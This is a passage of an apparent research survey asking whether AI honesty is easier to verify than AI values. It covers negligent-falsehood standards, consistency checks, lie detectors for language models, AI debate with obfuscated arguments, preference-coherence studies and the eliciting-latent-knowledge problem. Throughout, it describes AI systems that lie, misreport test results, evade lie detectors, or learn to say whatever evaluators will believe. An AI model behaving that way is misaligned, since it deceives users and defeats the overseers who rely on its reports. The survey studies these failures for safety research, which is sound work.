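A simple ban on false statements would not work either, because evaluators do not always know what is false. Evans and colleagues instead begin with "suspected falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The acceptable likelihood depends on the setting and on how confidently the system spoke. They would penalize a suspected falsehood only if it was also negligent, meaning that an AI system could feasibly have recognized that it was unacceptably likely to be false. Evaluators would consider what information the system had, how well AI systems of the time understood the subject, and what standard of care applied in that field.

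Evans and colleagues would ignore the system's motive, whereas courts in fraud cases excuse a sincere mistake. A false statement misleads its audience whether or not the speaker believed it, and judging motive would again require evaluators to identify the system's beliefs. If evaluators penalize every falsehood that the system should have recognized, they don't need to pick out the lies. Evans and colleagues also rejected a test based on harm, because evaluators would have to trace the consequences of each statement, and some victims never learn they were deceived.

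One way to judge whether an AI's false claim is negligent is to compare the AI with similar systems. In the paper's example, an AI that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly all similar systems would describe the same hats more accurately or answer "I don't know." Evaluators would not use the system's own ability as the standard, because companies could then benefit from deploying systems that seemed weak.

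That comparison fails if every system in the trade has the same incentive to exaggerate. Evaluators could instead score statements for accuracy from 0 to 1 and train a group of benchmark AI systems to predict the scores. A statement would count as negligent if both the evaluators and the benchmark systems scored it below some threshold.

To rate a whole system, evaluators need to keep many half-truths from outweighing a clear falsehood. Evans and colleagues suggest measuring the badness of each claim as (1 − accuracy)^a, where a larger *a* gives more weight to severe falsehoods. With a = 1, four claims of accuracy 0.75 total 4 × 0.25 = 1, the same as one outright falsehood. With a = 2, they total 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, while the outright falsehood still counts as 1.

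The table applies the standard to the coding assistant's report that all the tests pass.

| What happened | Honest? | Negligent falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| The log lists three failures, and the assistant misreads it | Yes | Yes |
| The log lists three failures, and the assistant knows it | No | Yes |
| Three tests fail, but a faulty test program shows them passing | Yes | No |
| The tests pass, but an old log has led the assistant to believe they fail | No | No |

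To reach these verdicts, an auditor would rerun the tests and give the same log to several other assistants. If those assistants report the three failures, the statement was negligent. She can decide this without examining motives, but she doesn't learn whether the assistant lied. In the case of the faulty test program, the developer might still be responsible if it should have supplied a working one.

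### Certification and follow-up questions

Evans and colleagues describe two ways to apply the standard. Certifiers would evaluate a system before its release, and adjudicators would judge statements that people complained about afterwards.

Certifiers would estimate how often a system states negligent falsehoods. If the rate is one in a thousand, they would need thousands of mostly automated test conversations that resemble real ones. They would also search for the worst cases. They probably could not demand that a system never state a negligent falsehood on any input, so Evans and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement, that it never lie to conceal an earlier mistake. Certifiers would also need some assurance that the company had released the same system they tested. The paper offers no general technical solution to this, but suggests occasional audits and severe penalties.

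Honesty would still have a place in certification, because if a system is usually truthful and its statements always match its apparent beliefs, its rare falsehoods are less likely to be the kind selected to do harm.

Users could get more out of such a guarantee through what Evans and colleagues call "truthfulness amplification", which means asking follow-up questions to check whether an earlier statement was misleading or incomplete. Suppose the programmer asks about all the tests and the assistant replies that the login tests pass. The programmer can then ask, "If I ran every test now, would any fail?" If the assistant wrongly says no, it has stated a falsehood that an adjudicator can check.

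Users could also ask the system whether they would change their minds after researching the subject for a day, or whether an independent auditing firm would judge the last three minutes of conversation misleading. If the firm had published enough earlier judgments, the second question would have one clearly truthful answer. Amplification can only extend trust that users already have in a system's direct answers. It also requires users to think to ask and the system to answer.

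### What the standard does not reach

A system can mislead people with true statements. An assistant might recommend a software library by listing its real strengths and leaving out a security flaw. Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to avoid this too, but consider "broad truthfulness" too vague for a fair and precise standard. However, the narrow standard could lead a system that benefits from misleading people to rely more on selection and emphasis, while its certificate made users less suspicious. Amplification would help a programmer who suspected an omission, but not one who never considered that the library might be unsafe.

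Someone must also decide what is false. Evans and colleagues themselves mention the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and worry that politically appointed evaluators might make partisan judgments that later evaluators would treat as precedent. Their safeguards include letting AI systems express almost any opinion with suitable caveats and having evaluators revisit their decisions as evidence changes. But somebody would still have to decide which questions were settled enough to need no caveat, and people often disagree about that. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on regulating AI errors, warns that accuracy often means agreement with a reference dataset, which is not the same as truth, and that stricter accuracy requirements may make users more likely to trust misinformation.

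The standard also depends on how much the evaluators know. In 2021 Evans and colleagues thought a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost any question, but they expected this to change. When a system knows more than its evaluators, they can either penalize claims they can't verify, which deprives users of the system's knowledge, or accept those claims, which lets the system lie freely.

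A system's statements about itself are hard to judge, even for expert evaluators. If a user asks, "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?", evaluators without reliable tools for examining the system have only indirect evidence, such as whether its actions fit its answer. Evans and colleagues expect this evidence to often be insufficient.

The proposal therefore gives only limited support to the view that honesty is easier to verify than values. Only truthfulness is easy to check, and only on topics where someone can find out the answer independently. The programmer can check a report about her tests that way, but not the assistant's answer about how it will behave once she stops supervising it, which is what she would most need to know to judge its values.

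### Whether a model's probabilities are its beliefs

In *Position*, Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan propose comparing a model's statements with the model's own probabilities instead of with the facts. If this worked, auditors could assess honesty on subjects they did not understand, and no official body would have to decide what was true. Their definition of honesty is broader than narrow truthfulness because it treats strategically incomplete answers as dishonest. They make honesty a fixed constraint, so a model may not exaggerate a treatment's benefits even if doing so would help patients stick to the treatment.

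The proposal depends on whether those probabilities are beliefs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If asked whether all the tests pass, the coding assistant might give "Yes" a probability of 0.9. That is the probability that "Yes" comes next in the text, which may differ from the assistant's confidence that the tests pass. The assistant could make the same claim with "They do" or "All green", each with its own probability. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) likewise argues that output probabilities apply to tokens, not propositions, so it is at best unclear how to infer degrees of belief from them.

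A lie learned in training is harder to catch. Suppose training rewarded the assistant for reporting success, so it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 even after reading the three failures. If it then says it is certain, its stated confidence matches its probabilities, and it passes the audit. Rephrasing the question would catch an assistant that adjusts its confidence to its listener, but not one that tells everybody the same falsehood.

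A belief should also guide what a system does, so an auditor could check whether the assistant keeps looking for bugs after giving "Yes" a probability of 0.99. If it does, the number probably reflects what it tends to say rather than what it believes. Omissions are also hard to assess, because a low probability of mentioning a security flaw doesn't show whether the model knew about it.

The 2024 paper also finds problems with the alternatives. It rejects a model's reported confidence as unreliable. Consistency across repeated answers may be informative under certain conditions, but no clear mechanism guarantees this. So even if models have degrees of belief, researchers may not be measuring them.

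Other researchers have continued to work on honesty by trying to establish what a model believes separately from what it says. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), the source of the secret service scenario, measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with a belief that testers have elicited from it, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the known truth. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) treats dishonesty as a software defect called an "honesty bug", which is an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgment at the time it reports, including its judgment of whether it performed an action. The coding assistant would have an honesty bug if it claimed to have run the tests after judging that it hadn't. The definition applies only when both the claim and the judgment are definite.

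That condition isn't always met. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers can sometimes determine what a model takes to be true by examining its internal workings, but where they can't, honesty is "operationally undefined". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic, saying that researchers have so far been able to characterize dishonesty empirically in the most advanced systems.

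### A federal purchasing rule

No regulator appears to have adopted a standard of negligent falsehood. The closest official rule is probably *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a White House Office of Management and Budget memo that set conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. The models "shall be truthful" when users ask for factual information or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The memo implements President Trump's July 2025 executive order against "woke" AI. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their policies (Government Executive, 2025), and the Department of Energy (2026) has since issued a letter on applying the principles to its own purchases.

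Like Evans and colleagues, OMB asks for truthfulness rather than honesty, so agencies need not determine what a model believes. But the rule binds vendors only as a condition of sale. A commentary in Lawfare found it unclear how OMB expects a language model to determine whether an analysis is accurate. Agencies must at least request certain documents from vendors, such as acceptable use policies. The Lawfare commentary criticized the administration for exempting existing contracts, but Government Executive reported that the memo prompts agencies to review and modify them.

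The memo also requires "ideological neutrality" and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them. Federal agencies, which answer to the president, must therefore enforce both truthfulness and neutrality in the models they buy. Evans and colleagues feared political capture in this sort of arrangement, though the requirement doesn't show that anyone has misused it.

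## Consistency checks and follow-up questions

Evaluators can apply a truthfulness standard only where somebody can find out the truth. In other cases, they can still ask a system many related questions and check whether its answers are consistent.

People who expect consistency checks to work argue that truths are connected. A man who wants others to think the Earth is flat has to explain why, at noon on midsummer's day, a stick in Alexandria casts a shadow while a stick in Syene, far to the south, casts none. He also has to explain eclipses and time zones, and every answer gives a questioner more to compare. An honest speaker only has to report what he believes each time. If the argument is right, each new question makes a lie harder to keep up, and a patient questioner can expose it without knowing the truth herself.

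### Forecasts that have to add up

Nobody can check a forecast against the outcome when it is made, so Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) checked forecasts against each other in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Suppose the coding assistant gives a probability of 0.6 that an update will crash for some customer this month and, in a separate conversation, 0.5 that it will crash for nobody. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but add up to 1.1. If the assistant bet on its own forecasts, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the update crashes and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the assistant would spend $1.10 and get $1 back whatever happens. Traders call the seller's guaranteed 10-cent profit arbitrage.

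Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee, but they use a different betting scheme. The trader deals with an automated market that starts from the forecaster's probabilities. If he moves a probability from p to q, he earns log q − log p if the event happens and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. When the forecaster gives x to an event and y to its opposite, the most he can guarantee himself is

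−2 log(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y)).

For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, the logarithmic measure is about 0.01, which the researchers set as the threshold for failing a check. The logarithms matter when forecasts are near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, so the plain bets would yield the same 10 cents. But the second forecast gives a 1% chance to something the first implies is 11% likely, and the logarithmic measure is about 0.057, more than five times as much.

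They wrote ten such checks, including one for conditional forecasts. An assistant that gives 0.5 to the update shipping on Friday, and 0.4 to a crash if it does, should give 0.2 to both happening. The researchers applied the checks to forecasters built on eight language models, using 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 they generated from news articles. All the answers became known by the end of August 2024, after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could also score accuracy. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.6 for something that happens scores 0.16.

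The more consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. The correlation between a forecaster's overall inconsistency and its Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the set of questions and the measure of inconsistency. The conditional check was the most informative, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.92. The check on an event and its opposite was much less informative. On the arbitrage measure, its correlation was 0.60 for questions from forecasting sites and −0.36 for the news questions, where the less consistent forecasters were somewhat more accurate.

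Some of this correlation arises because better models do better in general. Paleka and colleagues note that the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.38 and 0.55 on the two sets of questions. They tested only a small selection of forecasters. Even strong models were often inconsistent. OpenAI's o1-mini, which they counted among the best reasoning models at the time, failed the event-and-opposite check on more than half of the pairs in both sets.

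The researchers then tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted the answers until they agreed. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program had used, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything also passes several of the checks, including event-and-opposite. So the correlation may not hold if developers train models to pass the checks, as Paleka and colleagues point out.

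Waiting for the event can expose a forecaster that is consistent but wrong, which consistency checks alone can't do. One outcome is seldom enough, because if an assistant gives a program a 0.6 probability of crashing and it doesn't crash, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong. The programmer would need many such forecasts to see whether about 60 in 100 of the events happen. A long record can also show errors that are all in the same direction. If a sales assistant's delivery estimates are too early mainly when customers are hesitant, its owner has reason to suspect it of lying, though it may believe its estimates.

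Outcomes may also arrive too late. If the programmer ships the update because the assistant put the chance of a crash at 1%, she learns that the forecast was bad only after the crash has harmed customers. If she holds the update back, she may never learn whether it would have crashed. A system that meant to deceive her only once, about something she could not undo, could have an excellent record until then. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that will be settled in 2028. Anyone can score a forecaster's consistency on them now, but nobody can score its accuracy until the questions are settled.

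### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

An inconsistent forecaster is usually confused, but Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, studied models that gave wrong answers on purpose, or at least on instruction. They count a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly under ordinary conditions. When they told GPT-3.5 to lie and then asked about the lie, the model reaffirmed it in more than 80% of cases. It never admitted lying when they asked, "Did you just lie?"

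"How to Catch an AI Liar" presents a lie detector that can be used without knowing whether the statement being checked is true. After GPT-3.5 makes a claim, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in London, the detector asks it 48 yes/no questions, which are the same whatever the claim was. Of these, 24 concern lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"), 10 are factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and 14 have no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no, or a question in an invented language. The detector asks each question from the same saved point in the conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted answers, then estimates the probability that the original statement was a lie. The researchers fitted it to about 1,800 lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5.

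The table gives the detector's AUROC in settings it had not met, without any refitting.

| What the detector faced | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 lying about new topics | Above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 lying about one assigned topic only | 0.98 |
| Four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, two small open models, told to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| Five versions of the small model LLaMA-7B trained to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
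| Role-play with a motive to lie but no instruction to | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

The score for agreeing with a user was below chance. It rose to 0.74 when the researchers replaced the yes/no answers with the probabilities the model had assigned to "yes" and "no". Outsiders can't always see those probabilities.

The detector also seemed to distinguish lies from mistakes. When the researchers took a model that was answering truthfully and replaced its correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. But its scores closely followed how likely the model was to lie in its *next* answers, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.96. It could raise a false alarm over a model that had been told to lie but hadn't yet said anything false, and it could miss a lie if the researchers had since told the model to be truthful. It was measuring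 the model's current tendency to lie rather than whether a particular earlier statement was a lie.

The method works because these models, once they had lied, also answered unrelated questions oddly. It doesn't depend on logical connections between truths, since nothing about Venezuela contradicts a claim about the Eiffel Tower. Pacchiardi and colleagues suspected that it would work less well on more capable liars. The factual questions were already almost useless in the role-play scenarios, with an AUROC of 0.53, because a model that lied to make a sale still answered geography questions correctly. They had more hope for the nonsense questions, which have no obviously safe answer for a liar, but they didn't understand why those worked. They also didn't test lies that a model had learned as a side effect of reinforcement learning.

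The detector would probably stop working if developers trained a model against it, since the model would only have to learn suitable answers to 48 fixed questions. Models also seem able to evade it without such training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that a detector of this kind did no better than chance on models trained to lie.

### Cross-examining copies of a debater

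AI debate comes closer to testing whether a liar gets caught in contradictions. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question before a human judge who knows less than either of them. They narrow their disagreement to smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that the judge can decide. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported on experiments that OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019 with people as the debaters. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics problem and the other a wrong one. The dishonest debaters often got away with being vague.

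In one of the problems, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the judge has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that it rises, because a cube with a bubble displaces less water than a solid cube of the same size but melts into just as much. If "the same size" means the same volume, the cube with the bubble does displace less, but it also melts into less. If it means the same weight, both cubes displace the same amount of water and melt into the same amount. The debater can switch between the two meanings depending on which half of the argument is challenged.

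Barnes and colleagues dealt with this by letting each debater cross-examine saved copies of the other. Each copy is the opponent as it was just after writing the statement in question, so it doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to, and it can't confer with other copies. The honest debater asks the copies what "the same size" means. If they agree on one meaning, he can attack the half of the argument that is false on that meaning. If they give different meanings, he can quote both to the judge. The researchers could only approximate this with people, but software can be copied exactly. They thought it helped in practice. In theory, with debaters of unlimited computing power, it greatly extends what a judge can settle, from PSPACE, a class of problems that need only a modest amount of memory, to NEXP, a class whose proofs can be exponentially long.

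Separate copies can also contradict each other without lying. A language model picks its words partly at random, so two copies of an honest assistant may describe the same log differently. The OpenAI rules let a debater ask a question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer he liked. If an honest copy makes a mistake 5% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in ten answers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A programmer who questions ten copies of her assistant should therefore compare their rate of disagreement with the rate on questions the assistant has no reason to lie about.

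Cross-examination fails against a debater who doesn't know where his own argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it has no prime factors picks a number X and makes two claims, that there are none below X and that there are none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but he can't say which without knowing something about the factors. Copies of the dishonest debater won't contradict each other, because they don't know which claim is false either.

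Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than proving that they exist. But they built arguments of this type that were hard to distinguish from honest ones for every physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater chooses a plausible supporting claim that has about an even chance of being true even if his answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, he is probably relying on several false claims without knowing which ones. He disbelieves only his conclusion, so he can answer follow-up questions about everything else as an honest person would.

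The debaters can't write out the whole argument for the judge to check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a version of the computation that a human could follow may be far too long for even the AI to produce.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the debater making the argument has to defend it more precisely. This debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, only gives each one a probability. Alice then picks one and argues that Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. In the RSA example, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a probability of one half. She can't show that either figure is wrong, because she doesn't know the factors, and her conclusion doesn't follow from those probabilities, so Bob wins without finding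 the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can do this, on average, with about as much computation as Alice uses. They revised the paper in July 2026 after finding an error in the main theorem.

Some true claims lose under these rules. Suppose an honest argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must hold. If each step has a probability of 0.999, the conclusion has a probability of about 0.90, but if each has a probability of 0.99, the conclusion's probability falls to about 0.37. No human judge can reliably tell 0.999 from 0.99, so Bob can defeat the argument by being slightly too pessimistic about every step. The proof that an honest Alice wins therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't much affect the conclusion. The proof that a dishonest Alice loses doesn't need this assumption. A safety method should fail in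 this direction, but Barnes and Christiano had found that honest arguments about physics often required the judge to be at least 99% confident in single steps. It is not known how many useful truths have a stable argument. This kind of debate also rewards correct answers whether or not the debater believes them.

### What a contradiction is worth

A contradiction is good evidence of lying only if honest systems seldom contradict themselves. On one set of questions about events and their opposites, o1-mini failed a consistency check 58% of the time. If that is its failure rate when sincere, and it would fail 70% of the time when lying, then a failure multiplies the odds that it is lying by only 70/58, or about 1.2. The same test would be much more informative with a model that failed 2% of the time when sincere, provided that its lies hadn't become more consistent too. A model that reasons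 well enough to keep its true beliefs consistent can probably keep a false story consistent as well.

Prompts can change what a model believes, as one apparently did with Gemini, so two copies of an assistant that have read different things can contradict each other without either being insincere or careless.

Some lies are connected to very few facts that could contradict them. If the programmer asks the assistant whether it would behave the same way unsupervised, every copy can say yes every time, and the lie will fit with everything she sees until the assistant acts on its real intention. The claim that the Earth is flat is a poor model for this type of lie, because the world is full of evidence about the Earth's shape.

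### Testing preferences for coherence

Preferences can also contradict each other. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, an observer can notice the contradiction without knowing anything about drinks. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues applied this idea to 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B" to indicate which it preferred, swapping the order to cancel any bias toward the first option.

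Models don't always choose the same way twice, so the researchers assumed that each outcome x has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time, since Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. The better the predictions, the closer the model comes to having one ranking of everything.

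Larger models were more coherent. Cycles like the one with tea, coffee and milk appeared in less than 1% of the triples sampled from the largest models, compared with a quarter if the choices were coin flips. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility in their own rankings more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

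Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny such a preference if asked outright. The denial would contradict its choices, but it might not be a lie, because GPT-4o may be unaware that its choices add up to this ranking. People also often hold principles that their choices don't follow, which is why economists separate stated preferences from revealed ones. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse with their decisions in concrete cases. By this standard, Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured stated preferences, as they acknowledge, since a model gives nothing up by answering "A".

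Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such rankings influence anything else. They repeated the measurement on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and found them just as coherent. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of unseen choices on average. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from near either the top or the bottom of that model's own ranking. Other language models judged which piece was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised. The pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is no better than chance.

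Zhou and Ackerman ruled out two other explanations for the null result, that the judges couldn't see differences in quality and that the models were already doing their best. When they urged a model to try hard, its work beat the ordinary version 76.8% of the time, and when the promised outcome was harmful, the work got worse. Their experiment leaves room for preferences to matter elsewhere, since a conscientious writer might work equally hard for any sponsor and still care who got the money. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study which found that models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

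Other replies question whether a single ranking can describe a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's inconsistencies as random noise. If that is right, a model that prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, among other choices, and finds that the inconsistencies are structured rather than random. Such a model may hold several rankings and switch between them. A single fitted ranking would then average over different sets of values, and an auditor who relied on it might not be able to predict what the model does in a particular situation.

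Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar problem when models judge what *somebody else* would pay. If a model thinks a customer would pay $30 for one lamp and $20 for another, it should also think she would add $10 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers didn't fit any single utility function. This is evidence about how well models track a person's preferences, and only indirectly about the models' own preferences.

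Choices with consequences seem more informative than questions about preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' trade-offs from the actions they chose when outcomes were uncertain. These revealed preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

### What is left of the asymmetry

Researchers can test preferences for coherence in much the same way as statements. They ask many related questions, fit a single set of probabilities to the statements or a single ranking to the preferences, and measure how badly it fits. A good fit doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, the reports sincere or the values good. A model that lies consistently would pass, and so would one with consistent but terrible aims. Honesty is therefore not much easier to verify than values using consistency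 checks.

A contradiction means more between statements than between preferences. If the assistant reports that a test passed and also that the same run of it failed, one report must be false. If it puts speed ahead of safety on Monday and safety ahead of speed on Tuesday, neither choice is false, and the deadlines may have differed. Later events can also disprove a statement about the world, but not a preference.

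But a statement *about* one's preferences is partly a prediction of one's own behavior, and later behavior can contradict it. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment checked for such contradictions. Researchers can repeat it in any situation they can set up, so for reports about goals, checking honesty and checking values both mean watching what the system does.

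## Why correct answers in testing do not prove honesty

A system that answers every checkable question correctly may still be dishonest about the rest, because it could be following a rule other than honesty that gives the same answers wherever people can check.

### The diamond vault

The standard illustration is a thought experiment from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). A diamond sits in a vault full of sensors, locks and traps that are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI operates them. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate some of the predicted videos, and the system learns to choose actions that lead to videos they like.

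A video that shows the diamond in place doesn't prove that the diamond is safe. Some sequences of actions might let a thief swap it for a fake or tape a photograph over the camera lens. The predictor can get the resulting video right only if its internal model of the vault includes the tampering. In some sense, then, the system has the information the owner needs, and she would like to get it by asking. Christiano and colleagues call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the person who asks.

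Suppose the developers add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions in English. They train it on scenes people fully understand, perhaps by letting a weak AI run the vault so that any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will then answer honestly about scenes people don't understand.

The reporter could score perfectly in this training by following either of two rules. An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call a "direct translator", reads where the diamond is from the predictor's picture of the vault and puts that into human terms. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would conclude. The two agree whenever people judge the scene correctly. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the honest reporter says that the diamond is gone and the human simulator says that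 it is safe.

If the people who grade the training answers make even one mistake, the human simulator does better because it copies the mistake. If they make none, training favors neither rule. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) points out that even a million cases in which the diamond is safe and people approve cannot show whether "good" means that the diamond is safe or that people think it is.

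The trainers could try to tell the two reporters apart with harder scenes. One person might operate the vault and try to fool the observers by exploiting a weakness in its software. She could label the scene correctly even if the observers never thought of that weakness, so a reporter that copied the observers would fail. But a reporter that simulated a more careful person, who checks for every software weakness, would pass and still miss tampering that relied on physics no human knows. Better checking reduces the number of scenes on which the two reporters disagree, but some will remain as long as the system's predictions rely on something its checkers don't understand.

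Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to plain facts, such as where the diamond is, and leave out questions about what the AI is trying to do. The difficulty they describe therefore arises even when nobody asks the AI about its values.

### What the 2026 theorem means by an honest answer

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states the vault problem mathematically, using a causal influence diagram. The diagram represents the world as variables joined by arrows that show which variables affect others, and it marks the agent's decisions and the score it earns in training. In one example, an AI answers questions about weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not whether the sun was shining. The developers can't directly reward correct answers about sunshine because nobody measured it, though the AI may be able to infer them.

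The agent has its own model of the world, A, which may differ from the true one. Suppose it has observed o and someone asks for the value of a variable Y. Its answer y is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′.

Under this definition, an honest answer is the agent's best guess, so two honest answers can contradict each other. Suppose the coding assistant gives a probability of 0.4 to no tests failing, 0.35 to one failing and 0.25 to more than one. If the programmer asks how many fail, its honest answer is "none". If she asks whether any fail, its honest answer is "yes", since the probability of that is 0.6. The paper acknowledges that people can read a question in other ways, for example as a request for probabilities, and that the definition would have to change to fit those readings.

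Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honest answers and true answers are the same. The paper illustrates these conditions with a football referee who calls offside from his linesmen's reports. One referee has linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they make a mistake, he repeats it, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but thinks they have taken bribes, so he overrules them. Both referees are honest but make wrong calls, the first because he lacks information and the second because he has a bad model of the world.

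The theorem covers agents with neither problem. It builds on an earlier result that an agent which performs almost optimally, however its environment changes, must have learned an almost correct model of that environment. If the agent's observations determine the answer, the true answer has probability 1 in the correct model and at least 1 − ε in the agent's model, where ε shrinks as the agent's performance improves. Once ε is below one half, the true answer is the agent's best guess, so an honest agent would give it.

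For such an agent, anyone who can check whether its answers are true can also check whether they are honest, without examining its beliefs. But the theorem applies only when the agent's answer affects nothing except its score, so it doesn't cover an assistant that edits the code it reports on. It also doesn't help with questions whose answers nobody can check.

### How the honesty result follows from a result about goals

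The paper's Lemma 1 is about goals in general. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same behavior is best for both in every training situation. For example, if the programmer examines everything during training, the same behavior is best for both assistants from Section 1, the one that wants the code to work and the one that wants to please the programmer. In such an environment, a training method that might produce any agent that performs perfectly in training might produce one with the wrong goal, which will then behave badly in some new situation.

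The proof uses an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly everywhere. This agent also performs perfectly in training, because the wrong goal and the intended goal require the same behavior there, so the method might produce it. It does badly by the standard of the intended goal when the two goals require different behavior.

Theorem 5.2 applies this to two goals an agent might have when it answers questions:

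- U gives one point for the answer most likely to be true, given what the agent has observed.
- Ũ gives one point for the answer that the evaluator believes.

The evaluator is whoever or whatever grades the answers. If it never makes a mistake in training, the goal of answering honestly and the goal of giving answers the evaluator would approve reward the same answers. The goals diverge in any situation outside training where the evaluator would make a mistake. Lemma 1 implies that training may therefore produce an "evaluation simulator", the paper's more general name for a human simulator, even though all the feedback was correct.

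The problem is worse if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. By Theorem 5.1, every agent that earns the highest possible score is then an evaluation simulator. If the programmer always counts a timed-out test as a pass, an assistant scores higher by reporting a pass than by reporting the truth. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If she misgrades 2% of answers at random, her most likely verdict on any answer is still the right one, so honest answers still score highest.

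This is the strongest form of the claim that verifying honesty reduces to auditing goals. To know whether an agent will answer honestly outside training, developers have to know which of two goals it learned. The proof also weakens one argument for the asymmetry, Christiano's suggestion that honest reporting should carry over to new cases better than good decisions do because there is one uniform way to report honestly. An evaluation simulator also follows one uniform rule, since it always says whatever the evaluator will believe.

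Still, a special case can be easier than the general problem. Someone auditing a system's values has to consider every goal it might have, but someone auditing its honesty only has to distinguish between the goals that might govern its answers. In the vault, the reporter is also separate from the part that chooses actions, so it could answer honestly whatever the rest of the system was trying to achieve. The theorem shows that honesty and values present the same kind of obstacle, but not that it is equally large for both.

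### What could favor the honest reporter

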